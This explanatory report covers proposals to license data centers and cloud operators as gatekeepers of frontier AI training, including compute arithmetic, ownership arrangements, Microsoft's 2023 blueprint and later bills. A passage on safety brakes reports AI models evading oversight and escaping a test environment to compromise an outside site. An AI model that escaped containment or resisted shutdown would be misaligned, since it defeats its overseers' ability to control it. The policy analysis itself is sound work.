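# Licensing data centers and cloud providers as gatekeepers of frontier AI training

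## Who owns and runs the computers that train frontier models

Data-center licensing is a proposal to require firms to hold a government permit to run the large computing clusters that train the most advanced AI models. To keep the permit, a firm would have to identify its customers, report very large training runs and refuse runs that lack approval. Microsoft proposed one version in 2023. The idea depends on the fact that companies developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) often train them on machines that someone else owns.

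### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model. The developer feeds text or other data to a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and adjusts them after each batch so that the network's predictions improve slightly. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference both need computing capacity, usually called compute, and can use the same machines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its stock-market prospectus that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article on the prospectus, estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, with most of the rest going to training, research and internal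 use. A regulator therefore can't tell from a lease or a building permit whether a particular data center will be used for training.

An AI chip, or accelerator, does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of how computing firms could help enforce AI rules, defines a node as a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. It defines a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work together on one task, and a data center as the facility that houses, powers and cools clusters.

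The calculations themselves are mostly multiplications and additions of pairs of numbers. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of them. (A chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the total.) From the hardware side the sum is:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

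A training run on 100,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would use about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of that peak for 100 days. Half as many chips running for twice as long would give the same total, as could a smaller number of faster chips from another maker, so a legal threshold in FLOP is harder to sidestep than one in chips or days. The developer and the firm that runs the machines can also calculate the total separately. The developer can use the size of the model and its training data (for common designs, roughly six operations per parameter for each word fragment), while the firm can use chips and hours without examining the model.

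People usually describe the size of a data center in chips or megawatts. The research organization Epoch AI estimates both from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It converts counts of different chips into "H100-equivalents", each equal to the peak performance of one H100 chip. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

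### The layers of a data center

Training a frontier model relies on several layers of business, and each can have a different owner. From the bottom up, the layers are the land and power connection, the building and its cooling, the chips, the network that connects the chips, and the rented service through which customers use them. The Information's *Desperation to Get Data Centers Online Is Reshaping Companies' Bargaining Power* describes each project as a matchmaking exercise among firms that secure land and power, firms that build and operate the data centers, lenders, and customers.

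Anthropic gets its data center sites and its chips from different companies. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), which draws on company filings, reports a twenty-year lease from TeraWulf, a company that began in bitcoin mining, for a site in Kentucky with roughly 401 megawatts of power. A financing vehicle bought Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic. It carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some of its power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so its chip supplier may well change while its power supplier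 stays the same.

Training a large model requires a fast network as well as chips, because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly, and slow links or mismatched chips leave the fast ones waiting. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI (now SpaceXAI), faced delays and chip mismatches when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its first large cluster in Memphis, to its other data centers. SpaceX then rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which wanted it chiefly to relieve usage limits on Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The number of chips at a site can therefore overstate how large a training run the site could host. Epoch AI's definition of a data center includes neighboring buildings that share a chip owner or facility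 operator, whether or not a network connects them.

The top layer is what most people call the cloud. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw computing capacity and runs its own software on it. Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to a finished model, where the seller controls the software. They include firms that use their own machines internally, so that a company cannot escape a rule by claiming it is not a customer.

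With so many layers, it isn't obvious which firm a license should bind. "Operator" here means the firm that runs the data center, whether it rents the capacity out or uses it. That firm is usually easy to identify, but less so under a strategy that Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, summarizing a Fortune report, says that outside partners supply the real estate and power and run the site day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A statute that covered only sellers of cloud services could miss such a site, because it may not involve anyone selling cloud services.

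### Five arrangements

A regulator would encounter five main combinations of owner and user. A hyperscaler is one of the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A neocloud is a newer, smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. The sizes below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the change log in its *AI data centers updates* (2026), and its list of chip owners and users. Megawatt figures give the power capacity available to the computing hardware.

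| Arrangement | Example | Chip owner | User | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler rents to an outside developer | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | about 1,037 MW (November) |
| Neocloud rents to a developer | Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 | about 210 MW; 125,600 Google TPUs (October) |
| Neocloud rents to a hyperscaler | Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | about 32,000 H100-equivalents (April) |
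| Developer owns its cluster | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | about 760,000 H100-equivalents (May) |
| Cluster built for one tenant | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | about 824 MW; 302,400 Nvidia B300s (November) |

These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI reports that its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. A site with more power doesn't always have more computing capacity. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene, but Epoch AI estimates that its chips are equivalent to 818,000 H100s, compared with 1,019,000 at Abilene. Epoch AI also warns that a site may split its chips among many jobs and users.

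Most licensing proposals are designed for the first arrangement, in which a large cloud company supplies a developer under contract. The two companies usually have other business ties. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, and both they and Microsoft sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Asking such a supplier to inspect the developer's work would therefore give that job to a competitor.

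A neocloud's customer may itself be a cloud company, which makes it harder to tell who is training a model. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of Nscale's site in Portugal and of Helios, a campus where CoreWeave, another neocloud, owns the chips. Microsoft also supplies OpenAI from several of its own sites. If Microsoft passed on rented capacity to another company, the neocloud would have identified its customer correctly but still not know who was training a model on its chips.

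When a developer owns the cluster it trains on, there is no customer to identify and no separate company that could refuse the work. This creates a conflict of interest for any scheme that relies on operators to enforce rules. A developer's cluster can also serve other companies. SpaceXAI trains its Grok models at Colossus 2, its newer site of about 946 MW, and Epoch AI also lists Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users of the site.

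A single-tenant cluster falls between renting and owning. OpenAI is the only listed user at Stargate Abilene, but Oracle owns the chips. In an adjacent expansion of the same campus, Microsoft is listed as both chip owner and user. The categories overlap in practice. New Carlisle also has only one listed user, and Epoch AI has moved Lake Mariner from Fluidstack's name to Anthropic's in its database. Colossus 1 changed category in a single deal in May 2026, when SpaceX gave Anthropic the site's entire capacity. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reported that capacity as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. A register of operators and users would need frequent updates to stay accurate.

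### What an operator can do, and what it cannot see

An operator grants customers access to its machines and can take that access away. It meters use for billing and tracks hardware performance to fix faults. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as "highly feasible" because operators control the hardware physically and through management software, and already cut off accounts routinely. An operator can also take milder steps, such as slowing a customer's access, shrinking its allotment, or stopping one job while the others continue.

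How precisely a company can cut off computing depends on what it supplies. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity could shut off power to the whole hall, but it has no customer accounts to suspend and little information beyond how much electricity is used. A cloud provider can suspend one customer's account, and it has records of who used which chips and for how long.

That firm normally cannot see the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues write that it therefore cannot check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, and it cannot block one model without affecting the rest of the account. It can probably infer from usage records whether a large job is training or inference, and it can estimate how much compute the job used. They made that assessment in 2024, for large jobs on an operator's own machines. Developers now spread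 work more widely. According to UA.News, Anthropic has its own software layer that distributes jobs across four families of chips, partly to depend less on any single supplier. Each operator would be able to meter only the share of the work that ran on its own machines.

A provider that can switch off its machines may not have the right to do so. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but Fortune (2026) noted that the press release contained no such clause. Musk also said either side could cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial 180 days, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. By contrast, neither party can cancel Anthropic's Broadcom leases except after a default, according to the draft prospectus described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion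 AI buildout*. A duty to withhold chips would have to work within agreements like the Broadcom leases or override them.

Airlines must already verify who their passengers are and deny boarding in specified cases, and banks must keep records, check identities and act against illicit payments. Lawyers and economists call a private firm a gatekeeper when the law makes it responsible for preventing violations by its customers because it controls something they need. AI data centers control computing power, which developers badly need. Anthropic told investors that future demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Data center operators can stop a training run, but they mostly cannot inspect its contents, and some of them are training models of their own. Should the law make these firms responsible for the training that happens on their machines?

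## What a data-center license is, and what Microsoft proposed in 2023

A data-center license is a permission that an operator must hold before it hosts a class of AI work defined by law, such as training runs above a FLOP threshold. Requiring one is the most direct way to make operators responsible for what happens on their machines. A public authority grants the license only to applicants that meet set requirements, and can attach conditions to it, suspend it or withdraw it. An operator without a license could still rent out its machines for other work, such as weather forecasting or film effects.

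### How a license differs from similar rules

Lawmakers and companies use "license", "permit", "registration" and "certification" loosely, so a scheme's name isn't enough to tell what kind of scheme it is. It helps to ask what the operator is forbidden to do without the permission, and what it loses if it breaks the rules.

| Instrument | What the operator may not do without it | What a breach costs the operator |
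|---|---|---|
| Data-center license | Host the covered AI work | The right to host that work, for a time or for good |
| Registration | Run a covered site without filing its details (the authority must accept any complete filing) | Usually a fine |
| One-off notification | Go ahead with a particular act, such as a large training run, without telling the authority | Usually a fine |
| Security certification | Advertise the certificate, or sell to customers that insist on it | The certificate and those customers |
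| Developer license | Nothing, because the duty falls on the company that trains or releases the model | Its customer, if the developer loses permission |
| Export permit | Obtain controlled chips in places where the supplier needs a permit to send them | Future shipments, and possibly fines or prosecution |

Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100-class chips wants to host a 100-day training run for a new customer. If the law requires only registration, the operator has already filed its name and address and can start at once. A notification rule adds a form about this run but requires no approval. A security certificate may reassure the customer but doesn't affect whether the run is legal. If only developers need a license, an unlicensed customer breaks the law by training, but the operator doesn't break it by hosting unless the statute also forbids that. An export permit may have determined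 whether the chips could reach the site, often long before this customer appeared. Under a data-center license, the operator itself breaks the law if it hosts the run without prior approval.

A data-center license approves the operator, but the regulator may never have reviewed the training runs the operator hosts. A licensed operator could therefore train a dangerous model for an unlicensed customer, unless its license requires it to host only licensed developers or approved runs. A proposal that licenses data centers without this requirement does not make them gatekeepers.

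These instruments can also overlap, depending on how the rule is written. Registration works as a license if an agency can refuse or cancel it and the law bans unregistered sites. A notification rule works as a permit for a single training run if it includes a waiting period during which the agency can object. Certification becomes part of a license when a statute makes the certificate an entry requirement.

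Losing a license is a stronger penalty than a fine because it ends the licensed business, whereas an operator can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But a regulator would find withdrawal hard to use, because it could cut off paying users of any models served from the same site, along with the training run that worried the regulator. A workable license would probably also need smaller sanctions, such as a ban on new training runs at one site.

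### Microsoft's blueprint

Microsoft proposed such a license in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published on May 25, 2023, and would have needed one itself. It had already built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and OpenAI developed GPT-4 there. About a week before the paper came out, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress to license the most capable models. Microsoft endorsed his request and called for a new regulator.

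Microsoft divided its proposed rules by layer of technology. Existing law would govern applications, such as a bank's use of AI in mortgage decisions. Developers would need a license for "highly capable" models, with conditions such as advance notice of large training runs, risk assessments, testing by internal and outside experts before release, and several checkpoints along the way. Data-center operators would need a separate license, mainly so that regulators could enforce the developer license. Microsoft reasoned that data centers are "an effective control point" because these models need so much computing power and such specialized chips and engineering.

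The scheme would impose obligations on both the developer and the data-center operator that hosts it. The developer would have to "know the cloud", meaning use an authorized and licensed data center. The operator would help the regulator establish that the developer had the right licenses. A developer trying to avoid oversight would then have to find an operator willing to risk its own license, or work outside the licensed system.

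To qualify, an operator would have to show technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and "potentially export control compliance". The security tests would protect a model's weights, the parameters produced by training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and Microsoft wrote that moving them across borders was "currently trivial". Microsoft did not define "safety architecture", but its proposals for critical infrastructure, described below, suggest that the term refers to a way of stopping an AI system from outside the software that runs it.

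An operator could pass these entry tests with strong locks and good network security, without showing that it can verify its customers or recognize a large training run. It has to check customers only after it receives the license, so the regulator would find out later whether the operator could do the monitoring that enforcement depends on.

Microsoft called the ongoing duties "worth considering" and worded some more firmly than others. Operators would have "a special role" in securing models against attack, which would probably include continually exchanging threat intelligence with the developer and the regulator. They "could assist" with export controls, and they would have an "obligation" to make sure safety brakes worked on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.

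The customer duty Microsoft proposed is narrow. In certain instances, such as sensitive uses, the operator should know the customers "who are accessing the model". Those are people or firms using a finished model, and they may have no contract with the data center. In a frontier training run, the developer renting the chips is the customer that matters. Microsoft addressed that relationship in its next paragraph, writing that operators with customer checks can help regulators "get comfortable" that developers hold the right licenses. It did not specify who should collect which data.

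### The telephone company and the bank

Microsoft compared its license to the rules for telecommunications networks and banks, and each comparison supports a different part of the proposal. In many countries a telephone company needs a license to run its network, but it doesn't have to decide whether each call is lawful. Many of the license requirements concern the network itself, which makes them similar to Microsoft's entry tests.

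The banking comparison supports the duties about customers. Under the "know your customer" (KYC) principle, banks verify who their customers are, judge how risky they are and monitor transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft's summary of KYC goes no further than detecting suspicious activity, and neither does most of what it asks of data centers.

A bank can see a payment's amount, sender and receiving account, which are often the facts that make the payment suspicious. A data-center operator normally has only usage records, so the comparison with banks works better for identifying who is renting a cluster than for judging whether a training run is dangerous.

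### Developers with their own data centers

Microsoft's proposal would also license developers and companies that run critical infrastructure to build or operate their own infrastructure, if they met the same standards as cloud companies. Microsoft wrote that licensing would leave developers with "several vendors from which to choose".

Letting developers qualify for data-center licenses spares them from renting from a competitor, but it leaves them to check on themselves. At its Prometheus cluster, Meta would verify its own identity, confirm that it held a developer license, and perhaps report its own training runs. The security tests would still have some value, because an outside attacker could steal Meta's weights. The customer checks would add almost nothing unless the regulator inspected the site or independently measured its activity, and Microsoft proposed neither for this case.

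### AI that runs power grids and water systems

Microsoft also wanted a separate rule for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems, emergency services and city traffic. Those systems could run only on licensed infrastructure, whatever the size of the model. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that act at least partly on their own, affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, and could do large-scale harm. An AI tool that helped a water company's staff write emails would fall outside the rule.

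The developer of a covered system would build in a safety brake, a way to disengage the system when it behaves unexpectedly. The company using the system would test and monitor it. The data center would provide "a second and separate layer of protection" in case the developer's brake failed. For example, if an AI system began opening the wrong valves at a water plant and its own software ignored the stop command, the data-center operator would have to be able to intervene from outside.

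This duty requires more judgment than cutting off a customer who hasn't paid. Disconnecting the AI could leave the plant without a controller, and the data center may not know whether staff are ready to take over by hand. Microsoft expected "close and regular coordination" among the company using the system, the data center and regulators. A statute would also have to specify who gives the order to stop and what controls the plant afterward.

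Microsoft anticipated the objection that an AI system might work around its brakes. It answered that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Claude and found them not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. That answer applied to the models of 2023. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts. Escaping a test environment is different from stopping a data center from shutting down machines, but the incident strengthens the case for a control outside the AI software. It also means regulators would have to test that control against much more capable systems.

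### What the blueprint leaves open

Microsoft described its plan as a set of early ideas, and its wording is inconsistent about which data centers would need a license. Anyone turning the plan into a statute would have to settle that first. The summary chart lists a "license for training and deployment of powerful AI models" for data centers, but the main text asks for licenses for centers "used for the testing or deployment of these models". Taken literally, the second wording would let a developer train a model on an unlicensed cluster and then move the weights to a licensed one for testing. "Testing" may be a slip for "training", since Microsoft also discusses reports of large training runs and refers elsewhere to data centers on which models are "developed and deployed".

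Microsoft's proposal also alternates between licensing operators and licensing data centers. If the company holds the license, a serious breach at one site could threaten all of its sites. If each site has its own license, a company that loses one could move the customer to another of its buildings. It can also be unclear who the operator is when a project has several owners. Under Anthropic Direct, for example, it could plausibly be either Anthropic or the partner running the site.

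Microsoft tentatively suggested that data-center operators report substantial uses of compute that look like large training runs, so that a regulator can investigate. It called this "one possible approach" and gave no threshold or deadline for reporting.

Microsoft's proposal also did not explicitly require an operator to check a developer's license before starting a run, wait for the regulator's answer after filing a report, or stop a run that turns out to be unlicensed. A court or regulator might infer a duty to refuse unlicensed runs, because knowingly hosting an unlicensed developer would be hard to reconcile with the scheme's purpose. But an operator that followed only the written proposal could report a suspicious 100-day run on its tenth day and keep renting out the chips while officials investigated.

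Under the proposal, an unlicensed operator could not host covered work, which meets the first half of the definition of a license. The proposal includes no penalty for a licensed operator that breaks the rules, leaving the second half to legislators.

The threshold for covered models poses a less obvious problem. Microsoft suggested starting with a threshold based on training compute, then replacing it "in short order" with a test of what the model can do, because developers keep learning to get better models from the same compute. A capability threshold may track danger more closely, but it would be harder for the data-center operator to apply. The operator cannot tell from usage records whether a model could help someone design a weapon, so it would have to rely on the developer or the regulator to say which training runs were covered.

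### Later bills that would reach operators

The following year, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, proposed a stricter version. Its *Release* (2024) announced a model bill, a draft for legislators to adopt or adapt, that would create a federal agency with powers over permits, hardware monitoring and AI emergencies. The blogger thezvi (2024) reviewed the draft section by section in *RTFB* and found separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment. The hardware permit would cover one specific collection of machines, and its holder would have to reapply before substantially changing or adding to them.

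The agency would score a hardware application on the applicant's plans for customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft. Microsoft's proposal had left customer checks out of the entry stage. The agency could also require outside audits, limits on compute use or liability insurance. Although the bill uses the term "permit", this is a data-center license in the strict sense because it requires prior approval, sets entry tests and applies to particular machines.

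Tying the permit to specific machines would prevent an operator from getting approval for a small cluster and quietly expanding it. Operators could also have to apply often, since the largest AI sites have been doubling in size about every seven months. thezvi thought the rule made sense if the process was fast and cheap for uncontroversial changes, but doubted that a government agency would reliably make it so.

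His larger objection was to the scoring. The agency would weigh an applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans, so following every written rule would not guarantee a permit. Officials could favor established firms or punish ones they disliked. He acknowledged that without this discretion, the rules would have to be tighter to stop companies from gaming them. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further and called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint usually means requiring official permission to speak or publish, so the charge looks more serious for a permit to release a model than for one to run a cluster.

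The Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use all or part of its draft bill (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The bill had no congressional sponsor on the day it was released, according to a press report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a forum post about the bill. In April 2025 the group published a successor, which its *Model Legislation* page describes as a bill about testing requirements for advanced AI.

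In December 2024, senators led by Mitt Romney took a lighter approach when they introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Congress. The owner of a "covered data center" would have had to report their name and the data center's location to the Commerce Department. Sellers of advanced chips and providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, internet address, place of use and beneficial owner (the person or firm ultimately in control), and to report customers who might threaten national security.

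The bill set the threshold for a covered data center at 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100-class chips at the peak rate used in the first section, or fewer if regulators counted the chips' faster low-precision operations. Running at 40% of its peak, a site at the threshold would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold for a covered model. A site half as large would take about 58 days and would not have to be reported. The data-center threshold could therefore miss sites able to train the models the bill was meant to cover.

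Owners that met the threshold would not have needed permission to operate, but they could have been fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report. A full year of fines would have totaled at most $365 million, about 1% of the $35 billion debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips. The bill would have let officials block a model's deployment after a safety review, but it gave them no power to approve training runs in advance and did not require data centers to refuse any. It lapsed without becoming law. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also would have imposed duties on cluster operators without requiring them to get a license.

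### The bills of 2026

Some federal bills of 2026 would regulate data centers by means other than licensing. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, before the summer's incidents with AI agents. It would bar the construction or upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, utility costs and the environment. According to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (2026), a commentary hostile to the bill, it covers sites above 20 megawatts with dense server racks or liquid cooling, as well as sites used to develop or run AI at scale. The Energy Department would also publish quarterly reports on each site and could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, according to congress.wiki's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). A moratorium is not a license, because operators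 have no approval to apply for. Existing sites could also keep training models with the chips they have.

The bills that followed the incidents focused on developers. On July 23 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as the frontier-oversight core of an earlier discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026). According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the draft applied to developers that had trained models with more than roughly 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would publish safety frameworks, report incidents and be audited twice a year. The draft's licenses were for the auditors. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but he thought it was harmful on balance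 because it overrode state laws.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Heffernan explains that it would also pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new federal department issued safety rules. Companies would then need government authorization, in effect a developer license, to develop or distribute advanced models. A company that broke the law could lose its authorization to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

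The bill might still affect operators. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, and if the system runs in a rented data center, the operator would be well placed to carry out the order. A summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, describes proposed penalties for "any person or entity" that tries to violate or circumvent the bans and pauses. Tom's Guide describes the prohibited acts as developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. An explicit operator license would settle questions such as whether renting chips to someone who does these things counts as a violation.

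| Proposal | What it would mean for operators | A license in the strict sense? | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy model bill, April 2024 | Separate permit for each collection of hardware, scored on customer checks and security | Yes | No congressional sponsor at release |
| Romney-led Senate bill, December 2024 | Large sites report owner and location; cloud providers check foreign customers | No: registration and customer checks | Lapsed |
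| AI Data Center Moratorium Act, March 2026 | No construction or upgrades; federal inspections | No: a construction ban | Introduced in both houses |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Main duties fall on large developers | No: the draft behind it licenses auditors | Introduced in the House |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Possible role in carrying out federal shutdown orders | Not as reported: developers need authorization | Introduced in both houses; no hearing or vote by early November |

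The compute thresholds in these bills would cover very different sets of firms. The Center for AI Policy's draft begins monitoring models at 10^24 FLOP. Running at 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100-class chips could do that much computation in about a month, so a fairly small cloud company could host such a run. The superintelligence bill's pause starts at 10^25 FLOP, which would take 10,000 chips the same time. The Romney-led bill used 10^26 FLOP, as does S. 2938, a Senate bill on testing advanced AI summarized by Congress Docket. Reaching that threshold in a month would take 100,000 chips. A license tied to the highest threshold would therefore apply mainly to the owners of the largest clusters. Using the lowest would cover many more operators and cost more to administer.

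After the incidents, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Los Angeles Times considered the superintelligence bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, and Heffernan cites a projection of 54 Democratic senators, six short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills still pending when the current Congress ends in January, and President Trump, who has resisted broad federal oversight of AI, could veto whatever passed.

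## Why control of compute gives a regulator leverage, and where it fails

Licensing operators is a roundabout way to control AI developers, since a government could simply make rules for the developers themselves. Supporters argue that a developer can hide or misdescribe its work much more easily than it can do without a huge number of chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the first full statement of this view. The nineteen authors, some of them at OpenAI, did not agree on which policies would be desirable. Applied to operators, their reasoning runs as follows:

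1. Training a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute.
2. Compute on that scale is easy to detect, count and withhold, and few companies make the hardware.
3. Much of it passes through a small number of operators.
4. An operator can refuse to supply it.
5. A rule on operators therefore binds developers who would ignore a rule on themselves.

### How much compute a dangerous model needs

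The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues. Developers kept paying for more because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute, data and parameters increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models is still growing about fivefold a year, and that the largest runs now probably exceed 10^26 FLOP. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, required $7 billion of hardware, including 200,000 chips.

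Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so someone who steals or downloads a model's weights can run a copy on relatively few chips, and regulators may never find out where. Sastry and colleagues therefore concluded that rules on how people use AI would not be enough for the most severe risks, and that governments also need some control over training.

Some potentially dangerous models need little compute even for training. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed human experts after a training run of fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. A thousand H100-class chips could complete that run in three days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data. A data-center license with that threshold would cover many small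 operators, and one aimed at the largest clusters would miss these models. Sastry and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend compute rules mainly for risks from "a small number of hugely compute-intensive general models".

### Finding and counting the chips

A regulator could not rely on public information to catch operators who never applied for a license, even though a large AI cluster needs a building, a power connection, cooling and usually permits, which should make it hard to hide. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They found about 500, which they estimate had only 10–20% of total capacity. They did better on the machines that matter most here, finding about half of the systems used in the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database. A regulator could find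 more by demanding records from utilities and chip sellers.

Finding a large data center doesn't show whether it holds an AI cluster, since most contain ordinary servers. An operator could also hide a cluster underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no underground AI supercomputer.

Chips are harder to count worldwide than in a single warehouse. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a more than fivefold range. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute, which is a lot of leakage from a system meant to keep chips out. The smuggling is weaker evidence against licensing operators, because a smuggler's customer takes possession of the chips, while a cloud customer only gets remote access, which the operator can end.

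Chip manufacturing remains highly concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and it depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, so a regulator that counted only Nvidia's sales would miss a large share.

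### Which developers depend on someone else's machines

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A handful of licenses would cover most of the capacity. But a developer could train without using any of the five. The remaining 29% comes to about 5 million H100-equivalents, if Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million is right. That is about 50 times what a month-long run of 10^26 FLOP requires, so the scheme would have to cover smaller operators too.

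How much the leading developers rent matters as well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five leading developers:

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Outside cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Outside cloud companies |
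| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their compute, account for about 48% of the total. For roughly the other half, developers don't rely on an independent company for access to the chips. These estimates are rough (Google DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million). The share that developers rent may also fall. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute.

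Even for those two, it isn't obvious what an operator rule adds. Both are American companies that American regulators can already inspect, fine or sue. An operator would give the regulator a second count of their FLOP and a quick way to stop a run, which is useful but not essential. The rule matters more for developers that regulators have trouble reaching, such as a foreign company renting chips remotely or a customer using a shell company. So the conclusion that operator rules bind developers who would ignore other rules seems right mainly for these customers.

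Operators also make money by granting access. Sastry and colleagues thought governments should therefore decide who gets it, and cloud companies should only carry out the decision.

### How a fixed threshold loses its grip

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, by improving the model's design, the training method or the data. This algorithmic progress weakens any license requirement that applies above a fixed number of FLOP, because developers can later train equally capable models below that number. Nobody knows very precisely how fast this progress is.

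Several estimates suggest that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of around three or four each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three of them: a halving every eight months from Epoch AI (a factor of about 2.8 a year), a guess of four from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about three from a study of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six.

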